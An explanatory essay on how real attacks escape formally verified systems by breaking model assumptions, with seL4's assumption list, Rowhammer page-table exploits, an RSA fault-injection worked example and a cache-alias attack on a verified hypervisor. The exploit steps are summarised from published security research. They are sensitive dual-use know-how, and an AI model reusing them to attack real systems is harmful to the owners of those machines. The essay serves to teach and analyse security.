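# Physical knowledge and knowledge of incentives in attacks that escaped verified models

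## What a security proof assumes, and two kinds of knowledge that find its gaps

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that software or hardware has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, cryptographic libraries, web browsers and compilers. When the property concerns security, one proof can rule out a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, while attackers deal with the real system, including its chips, its power supply and the people who hold its keys. Some attackers have exploited differences between the model and the system even though the proof was correct. Some knew how memory chips malfunction under unusual use, while others knew how heavy buying moves a price or what an official will sign without reading closely.

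Proofs used to take too much work for most software, so only specialists worried about the assumptions behind them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If proofs become common, a growing share of successful attacks will probably exploit the proofs' assumptions.

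### Models, specifications and proofs

A security proof is about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system. For example, an operating-system kernel is the program that controls which parts of memory other programs may use. Its model consists of possible states (the contents of every memory cell and register) and rules for how each instruction turns one state into another. The specification defines what must be true of those states, for instance that no program ever changes memory it has no right to write to. The proof shows that the specification holds in every state the rules can reach, whatever the programs running on the kernel do.

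Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof as a mechanised, logically sound argument applied to a formal model, which establishes properties of that model. The last few words matter. To conclude anything about a machine on a desk, its owner needs a further claim, namely that the machine behaves like the model wherever the property is at stake. With M for the model, S for the real system and P for the property:

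- M has P. (The proof establishes this.)
- S behaves as M does, in every respect that bears on P. (The proof doesn't touch this.)
- So S has P.

The claim that S behaves the same way as M consists of many smaller claims about the processor, the memory, the attached devices and the attacker. These are the assumptions, the statements about the world that a security proof takes as true without proof.

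### The seL4 list

The best-documented set of assumptions is that of seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that must run inside it). Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correct implementation, bug-free in a strong sense "subject to assumptions". The proof shows that the code implements its specification correctly, according to *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel. It took 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). Later proofs added integrity (no program changes data without authorisation) and confidentiality (no program learns data without authorisation). In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders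 of the verification, announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, again under the listed assumptions.

The developers publish that list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. It has seven entries:

- Assembly code. About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for touching the hardware directly, are correct.
- Hardware. The machine works as the model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
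- Hardware management. The code that looks after the caches (small, fast copies of memory) and the buffer that translates memory addresses is correct, and has no effect on how the kernel behaves.
- Boot code. Some 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a consistent starting state. The proof begins only after that.
- Virtual memory. The kernel uses this mechanism to wall programs off from each other, and the developers have verified that part. But the mechanism can also affect the kernel's own use of memory, and there the proof relies on conditions that people worked out by hand and could have got wrong.
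- Direct memory access. Some devices read and write memory without going through the processor. Either the machine has none of them, or they don't misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.
- Information channels. The model contains every channel through which information could travel. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

The assumption about information channels is unusual because the developers say they know it is false. A program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof doesn't cover timing. The theorem still holds, but only for the channels that the model contains. The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) includes a September talk on efforts, not yet complete, to verify protection against timing channels.

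The proof also makes two purely logical assumptions, that the axioms are consistent and that the proof-checking program checked this proof correctly. The developers advise worrying about the other seven assumptions first. On the supported processors, the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output.

The practical benefit of the proof is that the list of assumptions is short. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the people who built the original proof, telling a general audience in 2009, "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." Auditors and attackers can both use the list this way. The assumptions do need checking. In July 2026 the developers issued a version devoted partly to validating them, and the release notes, seL4 (2026), include a fix for a possible kernel crash during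 cache maintenance on older Arm chips, which falls under the hardware-management assumption. For the next version they audited code outside the scope of the proofs, and in seL4's announcement they thank Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

But a published list can contain only what somebody noticed. Murray and van Oorschot point out that some of a model's assumptions are never written down. Memory models normally have a rule for what happens when a program writes to a cell but none for a cell changing otherwise, so they imply that cells change only when written to. The Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption by repeatedly accessing rows of memory to flip bits in neighbouring rows.

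### Who could make an assumption true

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions into three kinds. Environmental assumptions are those that the people deploying the system can make true by configuring it properly. For example, the seL4 confidentiality proof they discuss requires users to switch off device interrupts, so every driver has to keep checking its device for events. This is a severe restriction for many users, but one they can meet. Attack-model expectations are assumptions about what the adversary can do, such as that a hostile program can't measure time. Defenders don't control these, and Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in them, because assuming a weaker attacker makes the proof easier. Domain hypotheses concern properties of the surrounding world that nobody configures, such as hardware performing to its specification.

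The seL4 assumptions fall into all three categories. Whoever builds the machine decides whether to leave out devices with direct memory access. That the hardware works correctly is a domain hypothesis. Ignoring timing amounts to an expectation about what attackers can observe.

This classification helps a defender because it sorts assumptions by who could make them true. It explains less about how an attacker discovers that one of them is false. "The memory chip follows its data sheet" and "the two officials who hold the key will not collude" would both count as domain hypotheses, but a person could be an expert on one and know little about the other.

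### When an attack escapes a proof

Murray and van Oorschot say that breaking into a machine running verified software does not refute the proof. A proof is a deductive statement about a model, and no observation of the world can refute a sound deduction. The claim that a deployed system is secure is inductive. It rests on observation, and one successful attack can refute it. Demonstrating Rowhammer on a verified machine therefore shows that the machine is insecure but leaves the theorem intact.

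An attack therefore escapes a verified system if the theorem still holds for the model but the real system has lost the property. The property here is a claim about the things the model's symbols stand for, such as actual secrets, memory or money.

Each condition rules out some cases. If the attacker exploits an error in the proof itself, the theorem fails, and the case is one of a bad proof. If an assumption is false but the property still holds, there is no attack. Murray and van Oorschot give an example of the second case. Khakpour and colleagues proved that one ordinary program on an ARMv7 processor leaks nothing to another, using a model of the instruction set some 7,000 lines long. For certain instructions the official ARM manual describes the result only as "UNPREDICTABLE", and the model treats these cases roughly as errors, which almost certainly matches no real chip. The mismatch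 probably does no harm to the property they proved, because the manual also requires chip makers to ensure that such behaviour gives a program no more privilege than it already has.

No one has counted how often false assumptions turn out to matter, but Böhme reports one discouraging result. Bognar and colleagues examined two small processor designs meant to shield sensitive code from the rest of the machine, both with formal security proofs. They identified nine assumptions and showed how to use each in a successful attack. One was that an interrupted program could only resume and never restart. Another was that all components used the same size of key. A patient reader of the design could probably check the assumption about key sizes without any special insight into electronics or human nature, so we can't assume that every attack that escapes a proof draws on one or the other.

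### Taking knowledge away

Many do, though, and the two kinds of knowledge are different. Physical knowledge is knowledge of how devices behave, including behaviour that their documentation leaves out. For example, the ARM manual forbids documenting an unpredictable result as having a defined effect, so the only way to learn what a given chip does with such an instruction is to run it and look. Knowledge of incentives is knowledge of what attackers and other participants gain, want or will do.

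An attack depends on one of these kinds of knowledge if an attacker who lacked it, but knew everything else, could not have designed the attack. "Everything else" has to include the formal model, the program and the published design. Otherwise every attack on a computer would count as physical, since every attacker needs to know what a processor is. Security researchers also usually assume that the attacker knows these things. Böhme cites Kerckhoffs's principle, by which a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public.

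If we ask which of the two kinds of knowledge an attack needed, the answer tends to be "a bit of both". The answers are sharper if we ask about four steps separately: noticing that an assumption can fail, making it fail at will, turning the failure into a loss for somebody, and judging whether anyone would bother. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides an attacker's work in a similar way, into choosing a target, getting access and turning access into money. He complains that researchers have studied getting access far more than the other two.

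One of Herley's examples, spying on somebody's screen or keyboard from close by, shows how the answers can differ from step to step. Suppose a system's designers assume that only the person sitting at a screen can see what appears on it. An attacker needs physical knowledge to notice that equipment gives off signals a nearby receiver can pick up. Making the assumption fail at will takes more physical knowledge, since reading a chosen screen on a chosen day is much harder than noticing a stray flicker on a laboratory instrument.

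Capturing a military secret is a loss in itself, but a thief who captures a bank password still has most of the work to do. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by some irreversible route. A mule can be used only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules rather than passwords limits password theft, something an attacker could not learn from studying electronics.

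Herley argues that an attack is worth attempting only if the expected gain, averaged over all attempts, exceeds the cost. Let d be the fraction of people worth attacking and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the visible signs an attacker uses to choose victims must be at least T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Herley guesses that d is about one in 100,000 for spying on screens and keyboards. If one attempt in twenty must succeed, the signs must be 5,000 times as common among worthwhile targets. The comparable ratio for mammography is about 14.5, after decades of work and millions of examples.

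An attack can be physically sound and still not be worth anyone's time. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) use a theory and two million attack signatures to make a related argument, that the large fixed cost of developing an exploit leads attackers to put the work off. Much of risk management instead supposes that attackers may use every weakness present.

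The judgement about whether an attacker would bother needs separate handling. It requires knowledge of incentives in nearly every case, so giving it equal weight would put Rowhammer in the same category as a confidence trick. An attack's category therefore depends mainly on the knowledge that the other three steps require. The judgement also goes out of date, because the value of what a chip guards can rise while the chip's physical properties stay the same. In Böhme's phrase, "security is a function of incentive", and a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

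### Payoffs and minds

Knowledge of incentives comes in two sorts: knowledge of how people think and knowledge of payoffs. Knowing that many people use a pet's name as a password is the first sort, because it concerns what people find easy to remember and what they fail to think of as guessable. Knowing whether a thief could profit from this habit on a large scale is the second. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, observes that a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but that finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A thief can work this out from prices and success rates, without knowing what dog owners are thinking.

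Payoff knowledge is knowing what an action earns or costs, without needing to know what the actor thinks. Knowledge of minds is knowing what people believe, trust, overlook or do by habit. Using a money mule can require both. Knowing that the rules about reversing transfers make a mule worth having is payoff knowledge. Recruiting one takes knowledge of minds, because mules often don't know what they are taking part in and the recruiter has to invent a story that an ordinary person will believe.

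### Worst-case reasoning

The proofs require neither physical knowledge nor knowledge of incentives. A proof about a kernel shows that memory stays separate for every sequence of requests a hostile program could make. Because this worst-case reasoning covers every sequence, nobody has to ask why a program would make those requests. Herley describes the outlook that goes with it, in which a single defender must block every possible attack because a single, sufficiently motivated attacker will keep trying until one works.

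Within the model, this is a great strength, because a worst-case theorem doesn't depend on a guess about motives that could be wrong. It covers spies, vandals and programs that make hostile requests by accident. Herley objects to applying worst-case reasoning to everyone. He notes that even if there were two million attackers, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people can't be facing a persistent personal enemy. Most people also neglect precautions and come to no regular harm. But he accepts worst-case reasoning for high-assurance settings, where verified kernels are mostly used, so his objection has limited force against them.

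In a security proof, "every action" means only every action that the model has a rule for. The proof also needs assumptions about what happens outside the model. If any memory cell could change at any moment, any device could write anywhere, and any official could hand over any key, a designer couldn't prove the system secure, because a kernel whose own records may change at random can't keep programs apart. The seL4 developers acknowledge that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people must validate it by other means.

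As a compromise, a designer can assume that at most one memory cell in each block flips, or that at most one official in each pair is corrupt, and prove that the system survives. Justifying a limit of one cell rather than three takes physical knowledge, and justifying the assumption that the two officials won't collude takes knowledge of incentives. Once these assumptions are settled, the proof can use worst-case reasoning within them.

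### The wrong attacker

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) is an early study of designers who settled such questions badly. Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, was an expert witness for British bank customers who denied making cash-machine withdrawals shown on their accounts. The banks usually replied that their systems could not be at fault. In the case, 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million (Anderson, 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). For the study, Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and reviewed victims' statements and the published literature.

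Cash machines of the time protected a customer's PIN with encryption, and their designers worried most about attacks on that encryption. Anderson found that most frauds came from implementation errors and bad management. He says the designers concentrated on what could possibly happen and neglected what was likely to happen. They wrongly assumed that criminals would have the skills of a government signals agency and that banks would be competent to install the equipment properly. They made the first assumption partly because the companies had hired their cryptographic experts from government, and those experts brought a military way of thinking with them.

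Nobody had formally verified these banking systems, so the frauds are not strictly escaping attacks, but the designers did have a model of the attacker, and the removal test works on the cases Anderson collected. In 1988, in the United States, criminals built a vending machine that accepted any bank card and PIN, and put it in a shopping mall, where it dispensed cigarettes while recording the card details and PINs. The scheme depended on knowledge of minds, specifically that shoppers will type a PIN into any machine that looks as if it should ask for one. Without that knowledge, the criminals would have had no basis for the scheme. In Italy, where most machines worked without a live connection to the bank, a customer could open an account, make several dozen copies of the card, and have accomplices withdraw cash with all of them at once. The thieves did this without deceiving anyone in particular,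 using published facts about the machines and a comparison of what dozens of withdrawals would bring in with the price of some blank cards.

Other cases fit less well. One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so a thief could write a victim's account number on his own card and still use his own PIN. Finding this flaw required little more than a close look at the design, yet it took criminals fifteen years. This suggests that how visible a flaw is in the design is a poor predictor of when someone will notice it.

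Anderson's evidence has limits. He was working for one side of a lawsuit, he withheld some material for legal reasons, and he offers a collection of cases with no count of frauds by type. His finding also concerns crime for money, in one industry, at a time when criminals there had easier methods than breaking ciphers. He warned that threats change, noting that organised crime in many countries had ignored cash machines for years and that the effect was dramatic once it took an interest. He wrote that he wouldn't be too surprised to see the Mafia build a machine to search for the keys that protect cash-machine networks. He added that this might well not happen, but that banks and their suppliers should work out how they would react if it did. His account of how designers came to defend against the wrong people still has support from outside banking. Anderson reports that a senior scientist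 from the US National Security Agency, having heard the results, confirmed that the military had the same experience.

One of his cases involves a worst-case rule. Cash-machine security originally aimed to prevent systematic fraud unless at least two members of staff colluded, so it had to withstand anything a single employee might do, whatever the motive. One bank applied this rule well. Two people controlled every unissued card and PIN in its branches, and its losses stayed low. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director sent round a circular abolishing several of these controls to save money, and losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments said nothing because making a fuss might have ended their careers.

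## Memory errors and injected faults

The main memory of most computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, full for one value and empty for the other. The memory cells are arranged in a grid, and all the cells in a row share a control wire called the wordline. To read or write any cell, the memory controller has to open its whole row by raising the voltage on the wordline, which copies the row into a buffer where reads and writes take place. The controller has to close that row before it can open another in the same grid.

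Capacitors leak, so the controller also refreshes every row (restores its full charge), normally every 64 milliseconds. Memory works only if no cell loses enough charge between refreshes to read as the wrong value.

### Rowhammer

Every time the voltage on a wordline goes up and down, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. Doing this once is harmless, but a row can open again after about 50 nanoseconds, which leaves time for more than a million openings between refreshes. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that as few as 139,000 openings could cause this effect, called Rowhammer, to flip a bit in a nearby row that the program never touched.

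A loop of a few instructions, which needed no special privileges, caused the bit flips. It read two addresses in different rows of the same grid, flushed both from the processor's cache so that the next read had to go to memory, and repeated. As a control, Kim and colleagues ran a loop that read only one address, which flipped no bits because the row stayed open. They found flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The modules came from three major manufacturers and are now several generations old.

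Rowhammer breaks the assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. This assumption falls under the hardware entry in seL4's list of assumptions.

The physical knowledge behind the attack came mostly from testing chips, and nobody derived the effect from theory. Kim and colleagues offered three hypotheses about how a wordline drains charge from neighbouring cells, but said they couldn't settle the cause without device-level analysis of the chips. Twelve years later, *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) still describes bit flips that existing device-level models did not explain, and offers simulations that narrow the gap between the models and the observed flips.

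### From flipped bits to control of a machine

Kim and colleagues thought that "with some engineering effort" their loop could become an attack that takes over a system, but they left that work to others. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, built two such attacks.

The first exploit targeted Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted machine code inside a sandbox. Before a program runs, a validator checks that it contains only instructions from a safe subset. This check resembles a small proof about the code, and it no longer holds if the code changes afterward. The exploit filled 250 megabytes with copies of a permitted jump sequence, hammered them, and read them back to look for flipped bits. If the right bit flips, the jump takes its destination from a register that the sandbox doesn't constrain. The program can then jump into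 the middle of a harmless-looking instruction, where the bytes of a constant also encode a forbidden system call. The exploit could use 13% of the possible bit flips in that sequence.

The second target was the page tables of Linux. A page table is the record that tells the processor which physical memory a program's addresses refer to, and only the kernel may write to it. The exploit ran as an ordinary program:

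1. It hammered random addresses in a large block of its own memory until it found a useful flip. Flips tend to recur in the same cells, so it could know in advance which bit would change.
2. It released the page containing that cell and mapped one file into memory over and over, which made the kernel fill most of physical memory with page tables. Filling 3 gigabytes took about 3 seconds. The kernel would probably put one of the tables on the vulnerable page.
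3. It hammered again. The flip changed a page number in one entry, which now probably pointed at another of the program's own page tables.
4. By writing to that table, it could reach any page in physical memory. It overwrote the beginning of ping, a small network utility that Linux runs with administrator's rights, and then ran it.

The kernel's code executed correctly throughout. A proof about that code would have remained true while the attacker took the machine.

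### Who knew what

An attack has four steps: noticing that an assumption can fail, making it fail at will, turning the failure into a loss, and judging whether anyone would bother. The memory industry took the first step. Manufacturers had known since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, that cells disturb one another, and they insulated cells better and screened finished chips. Intel filed several patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012. Kim and colleagues, most of them academic computer architects, published the code loop that produced the fault on demand. Dullien made the method more reliable by hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row.

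Security researchers took the third step. Matthew Dempsky proposed page tables as the target, and Seaborn picked Native Client because he worked on it and had written escapes from it before. Memory makers could presumably have taken this step too, but Seaborn and Dullien suspect that vendors saw only a reliability problem. The abstract of the 2015 Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* attributes this view to the element of chance in the flips, which seems to have made people think exploiting them would be impractical.

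I don't think the attack required the security researchers to know that somebody would be malicious enough to hammer memory on purpose.

A reliability engineer asks how often ordinary programs will produce a harmful pattern of memory accesses, while a security researcher asks whether any program can. The second question is about the worst case and doesn't refer to motives. Choosing page tables as the target didn't require knowledge of motives either. Page tables control which memory each program can reach, and the processor's manual describes them. Someone who knew nothing about what people want could read the kernel's specification, ask which stored bits would cause a violation if they changed, and choose the same target.

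Incentives help explain why the flaw exists. Buyers want large, cheap memory, so manufacturers pack cells closer together, which makes the cells disturb each other more. But an attacker can hammer a chip without knowing about these incentives.

### Memory in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, which watches for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It tracks only some rows, and attackers learned to overload or evade it, partly by automating the search for access patterns. Meanwhile, the chips became more fragile. Berger and Naseredini write in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* that flipping a bit takes over a hundred thousand row openings on DDR3 memory and tens of thousands on modern chips.

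DDR5, the current generation of memory for desktops and servers, at first seemed more resistant to bit flips. In 2024, an attack called ZenHammer failed to flip a bit on nine of ten DDR5 devices, SecurityWeek reported. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, then reverse-engineered the new defences and found only a few blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack has to stay in step with thousands of refreshes, so theirs detects missed refreshes and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 modules they tested and took over a standard desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Possible targets also include another customer's cryptographic keys on a shared machine, which were exposed on 73% of the modules according to SC Media's *DDR5 defenses circumvented by new Phoenix attack*.

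All 15 modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, so the result gives little indication of how common the problem is elsewhere. But owners can't update the chips they already have, and the researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that such memory would stay vulnerable for many years. They recommended refreshing it three times as often, which stopped Phoenix on their test systems but reduced performance by 8.4%. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that AMD chose a different refresh scheme and made it the default in new firmware for its Ryzen processors. Some users with manually tuned memory may now see crashes.

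Graphics cards have the same problem. For a year, Nvidia had been recommending error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026). In August 2026, an attack called GPUThor defeated error correction on Nvidia workstation cards and gained full control of the host computer (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

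The industry's next defence is to count how often every row is opened, instead of sampling a few. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls this a reliable solution, but says current DDR5 systems lack it. Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, cite attacks that get past per-row counting too. They propose reporting signs of hammering to an outside verifier, which can then cut off a compromised machine.

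### No known use outside research

Nobody has documented a criminal using Rowhammer. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 offensive papers containing 48 experiments and knew of no attack outside academia. They also found weaknesses in the research, including small samples, results that other teams can't compare, worn hardware, and scenarios that give the attacker unrealistic powers. In October 2026, Antipov still reported no confirmed real-world attack.

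A successful attack might go unnoticed because, as Herrmann and colleagues point out, the corruption starts below the operating system and leaves no reliable trace for software to find. Still, a decade without a known case is some evidence that attackers have easier methods, as one would expect from the work-averse attacker that Allodi and colleagues describe. An attacker has to run code on the victim's machine, learn how its particular memory behaves, and hope for a useful bit flip. That effort bears on the fourth step, whether anyone would bother to attack. Predicting the answer took knowledge of incentives, which the attack itself did not require.

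### Injected faults

An attacker with physical access to a device has other ways to cause errors. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) begins by noting that programmers tacitly assume the hardware executes their instructions correctly. seL4's developers list this assumption explicitly. It holds only within certain limits of timing, voltage and temperature.

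During each of a processor's clock cycles, signals travel through logic gates, and at the end storage elements capture whatever has arrived. Shortening a single cycle, known as a clock glitch, makes the storage elements capture a value before the gates have finished. A brief drop in voltage has the same effect because it slows the gates. Both methods disturb the whole chip, although a clock glitch can be timed to within nanoseconds. A laser or an electromagnetic pulse also lets the attacker target one part of the chip.

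According to Yuce and colleagues, a fault attack succeeds only if a storage element captures the disturbance, an instruction uses the wrong value, and the attacker then observes some effect and exploits it. The effect of a flipped bit depends on the instruction that uses it. In an addition it may corrupt one bit of the result, while in a load from memory it changes the address, so the program fetches unrelated data. Attackers can find a particular device's limit by gradually raising the intensity of the disturbance until errors appear.

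### An RSA signature in two halves

The classic fault attack is on RSA, a widely used digital signature scheme. The owner of a key chooses two secret primes, publishes their product N and a number e, and keeps another number d private. To sign a message m, the owner computes s = m^d mod N, the remainder after dividing m^d by N. Anyone can check the signature by computing s^e mod N, which should equal m. Anyone who can factor N can work out d and forge signatures.

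In a small example, N = 187 = 11 × 17, e = 7, d = 23 and the message is 5. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so many devices save time by computing the signature separately modulo each prime and then combining the two results. Here the results are 4 modulo 11 and 10 modulo 17. The correct signature is 180, the only number below 187 that leaves both remainders.

Now suppose a voltage glitch hits the second half and flips one bit, turning the 10 into 11. The device combines 4 and 11 and outputs 147.

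| | Modulo 11 | Modulo 17 | Signature s | s^7 mod 187 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 10 | 180 | 5 |
| Faulty | 4 | 11 | 147 | 71 |

The attacker checks the faulty signature with the public key and gets 71 instead of 5. These numbers still agree modulo 11, because the first half was right, but not modulo 17, because the second half was wrong. Their difference, 66, is therefore a multiple of 11 but not of 17, so the greatest common divisor of 66 and 187 is 11. Dividing 187 by 11 gives 17, and the attacker has the private key. Finding a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, whereas factoring an N of that size directly is not feasible on ordinary computers.

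The attacker doesn't need to control the error, because any wrong value in one half of the calculation reveals a factor, provided that the other half is right and the attacker knows the message. Crude equipment is therefore enough, as long as the glitch happens during one half.

It takes physical knowledge to notice that a chip errs at low voltage and to make it err at the right moment. Using the error to steal a key also takes number theory, which Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton supplied in the 1990s. Arjen Lenstra then showed that a single faulty signature is enough. Number theory is neither physical knowledge nor knowledge of incentives, but the attack still counts as physical because nobody could have designed it without physical knowledge. As with page tables, the choice of target follows from what the data do, since a private key lets anyone who holds it sign, whatever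 their aims.

### Putting the fault into the model

Once researchers know about a fault, they can add it to the formal model. In an ordinary model of a program, reading a location returns a value and leaves memory alone. Berger and Naseredini replace this operation with one that returns a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a value and a new state of memory:

- Ordinary read: Loc × Memory → Val
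- Read with faults: Loc × Memory → Dist(Val × Memory)

They change writing in a similar way. The rest of the programming language stays as it was, and the model needs no semiconductor physics.

One of their examples sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever, with x and y in adjacent memory rows. In an ordinary model x remains 1, but in theirs the probability that x is still 1 falls with every pass through the loop. In another, a bit flip makes a comparison fail that could never fail on perfect memory, and the machine runs code that the programmer had good reason to consider unreachable.

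They then prove that a known defence works. The blast radius is the distance, in rows, at which an access no longer disturbs anything. If the program accesses only protected locations, and any two protected rows are at least that far apart, the program behaves exactly as it would on perfect memory, whatever the probabilities of a flip. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The defence leaves much of the memory unused. With a blast radius of three, two unused rows must separate each protected row from the next.

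The theorem assumes a blast radius, which only measurements on real chips can supply. An attack called Half-Double has already flipped bits beyond the immediate neighbours, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that disturbance doesn't stay local on every chip. An attacker who finds that the true radius is larger than the assumed one can escape this proof as well, though finding that out would again take physical knowledge.

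In *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a limit, which they call the fault budget, on the number of injected faults in each run. Their tool rewrites a program so that any jump instruction may fail to execute, then explores the possible paths for all inputs at once. In compiled code, a jump usually separates the end of one branch from the start of the other, so if the processor skips it, both branches run. An earlier method assumed instead that a fault reverses a test, sending the program down the wrong branch. Zhou and colleagues give a small program that stays safe when the test is reversed but fails when both branches run, a failure the earlier method misses.

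They leave out arbitrary corruption of data, on the grounds that attackers can't easily predict or control it. That is a reasonable way to keep the analysis manageable, but the RSA attack works with an error that nobody controls. A device can defend itself by checking each signature before releasing it, which would catch this error because 71 doesn't match 5. But the check usually ends in a jump, so an attacker who can inject two faults may corrupt one half of the signature and then skip the rejection. An analysis that covered both kinds of fault would pass this device if it allowed one fault, but fail it if it allowed two. Choosing the limit requires knowing how many well-timed glitches an attacker's equipment can deliver in a single run.

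## Side channels in verified kernels and hypervisors

Rowhammer and injected faults cause errors in a machine. An attacker can also steal a secret from a machine that is working correctly, by observing how a program affects the hardware it shares with other programs. Such an attack uses a side channel, which is an effect of a program's execution that reveals information but was not intended as output.

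*The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) follows a long-standing division of such leaks by whether the attacker uses time. In a storage channel, the receiver reads a value, such as a register, flag or memory cell, that the sender's activity has altered. In a timing channel, the receiver measures how long something takes by comparing two clocks, and the sender must be able to speed up or slow down one relative to the other. Every program can use a count of its own instructions as one clock. A regular tick from the scheduler, the part of the kernel that gives programs their turns, provides another.

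seL4's confidentiality proof covers storage channels but not timing, because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification has no concept of time. Even for storage the proof has a limit. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), it covers only the processor's official, documented state, and only the part of it that the kernel is aware of.

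### One memory location with two values

The clearest side-channel attack on a verified system targeted a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems, called guests, on one machine and keeps them apart. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm had built the hypervisor for Arm processors and proved that it isolates its guests. A guest may prepare its own page tables, but before the processor starts using a new table, the hypervisor checks that the table gives the guest access only to its own memory.

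The proof used a model without caches. On a real processor, reading a memory location copies it into the cache as part of a small block called a line. When the hardware needs the space, it evicts the line. If a program has changed the copy, the hardware first writes it back to memory. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

Besides translating a program's virtual addresses into physical locations, the page tables record, for each virtual address, whether the processor may cache what it finds there. Two virtual addresses can lead to the same location, one with caching on and the other with caching off. Roberto Guanciale, Hamed Nemati and colleagues used this in *Cache Storage Channels* (2016), which also forms a chapter of Nemati (2017), in *Secure System Virtualization*, his doctoral thesis. The attack on the hypervisor's check works like this:

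1. The guest sets up a cached and an uncached address for one location, stores a harmless value there, and reads it through the cached address. The cache now holds a copy.
2. The guest writes a harmful value through the uncached address. The write goes straight to memory, and the cached copy stays as it was.
3. The hypervisor checks the location through the cache, sees the harmless value and approves it.
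4. The cache evicts the line. Since nobody changed the copy, the hardware discards it.
5. The processor uses the location, and this time the value comes from memory. It is the harmful one.

If the location is part of a page table, the processor follows a table that the hypervisor never checked, and the guest can reach memory outside its own partition. This sequence is impossible in a model without caches, because each location has only one value, and the check and the use must both read it if nobody writes to the location in between. Strictly, a theorem proved on a cacheless model still holds, but Nemati writes that the attack "invalidates the verification" of the software.

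The same trick lets an attacker read the state of the cache without a clock. The attacker arranges for the cached copies of many locations to hold 0 while memory holds 1, then calls a trusted service. The service's memory accesses push some of the attacker's lines out of the cache. When the attacker reads the locations back, each returns 0 if its line is still cached and 1 if it was evicted. Earlier attackers had to infer evictions from slow reads, which are easily confused with other delays.

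Guanciale and colleagues tried this on AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Fast AES software looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key, so an attacker who records which cache lines it displaces over many encryptions can work out the key. They recovered a full 128-bit key from an AES service on a Raspberry Pi 2, even though the service ran in TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors meant for such secrets. The attack didn't require measuring time, so assuming that attackers can't do so would not have prevented it.

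The group then repaired the system and the proof. A hypervisor can flush the relevant cache lines before it checks anything, or refuse guests uncached access to memory that holds page tables. Nemati proposes adding the data cache to the top-level security properties to show that such measures are enough. The main new requirement is that the cache and memory agree about every location the isolation depends on. The repaired proof accounts for caches, though it still makes assumptions about how they behave.

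Finding this attack took knowledge of processors, but most of it was public. Arm's architecture manual warns that mismatched cache settings for one memory location can leave the cache and memory holding different values for it. Recovering a key took more knowledge, because the attacker had to work out which memory accesses displace which cache lines on a particular chip.

### State that the kernel never reads

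Toby Murray and colleagues completed the seL4 confidentiality proof in November 2012, and their paper described a leak it could miss. Suppose someone moves the kernel to a new processor with extra registers, which the kernel never reads and, by mistake, doesn't clear when it switches between programs. One program could then leave a message in a register for the next, and the proof might still hold.

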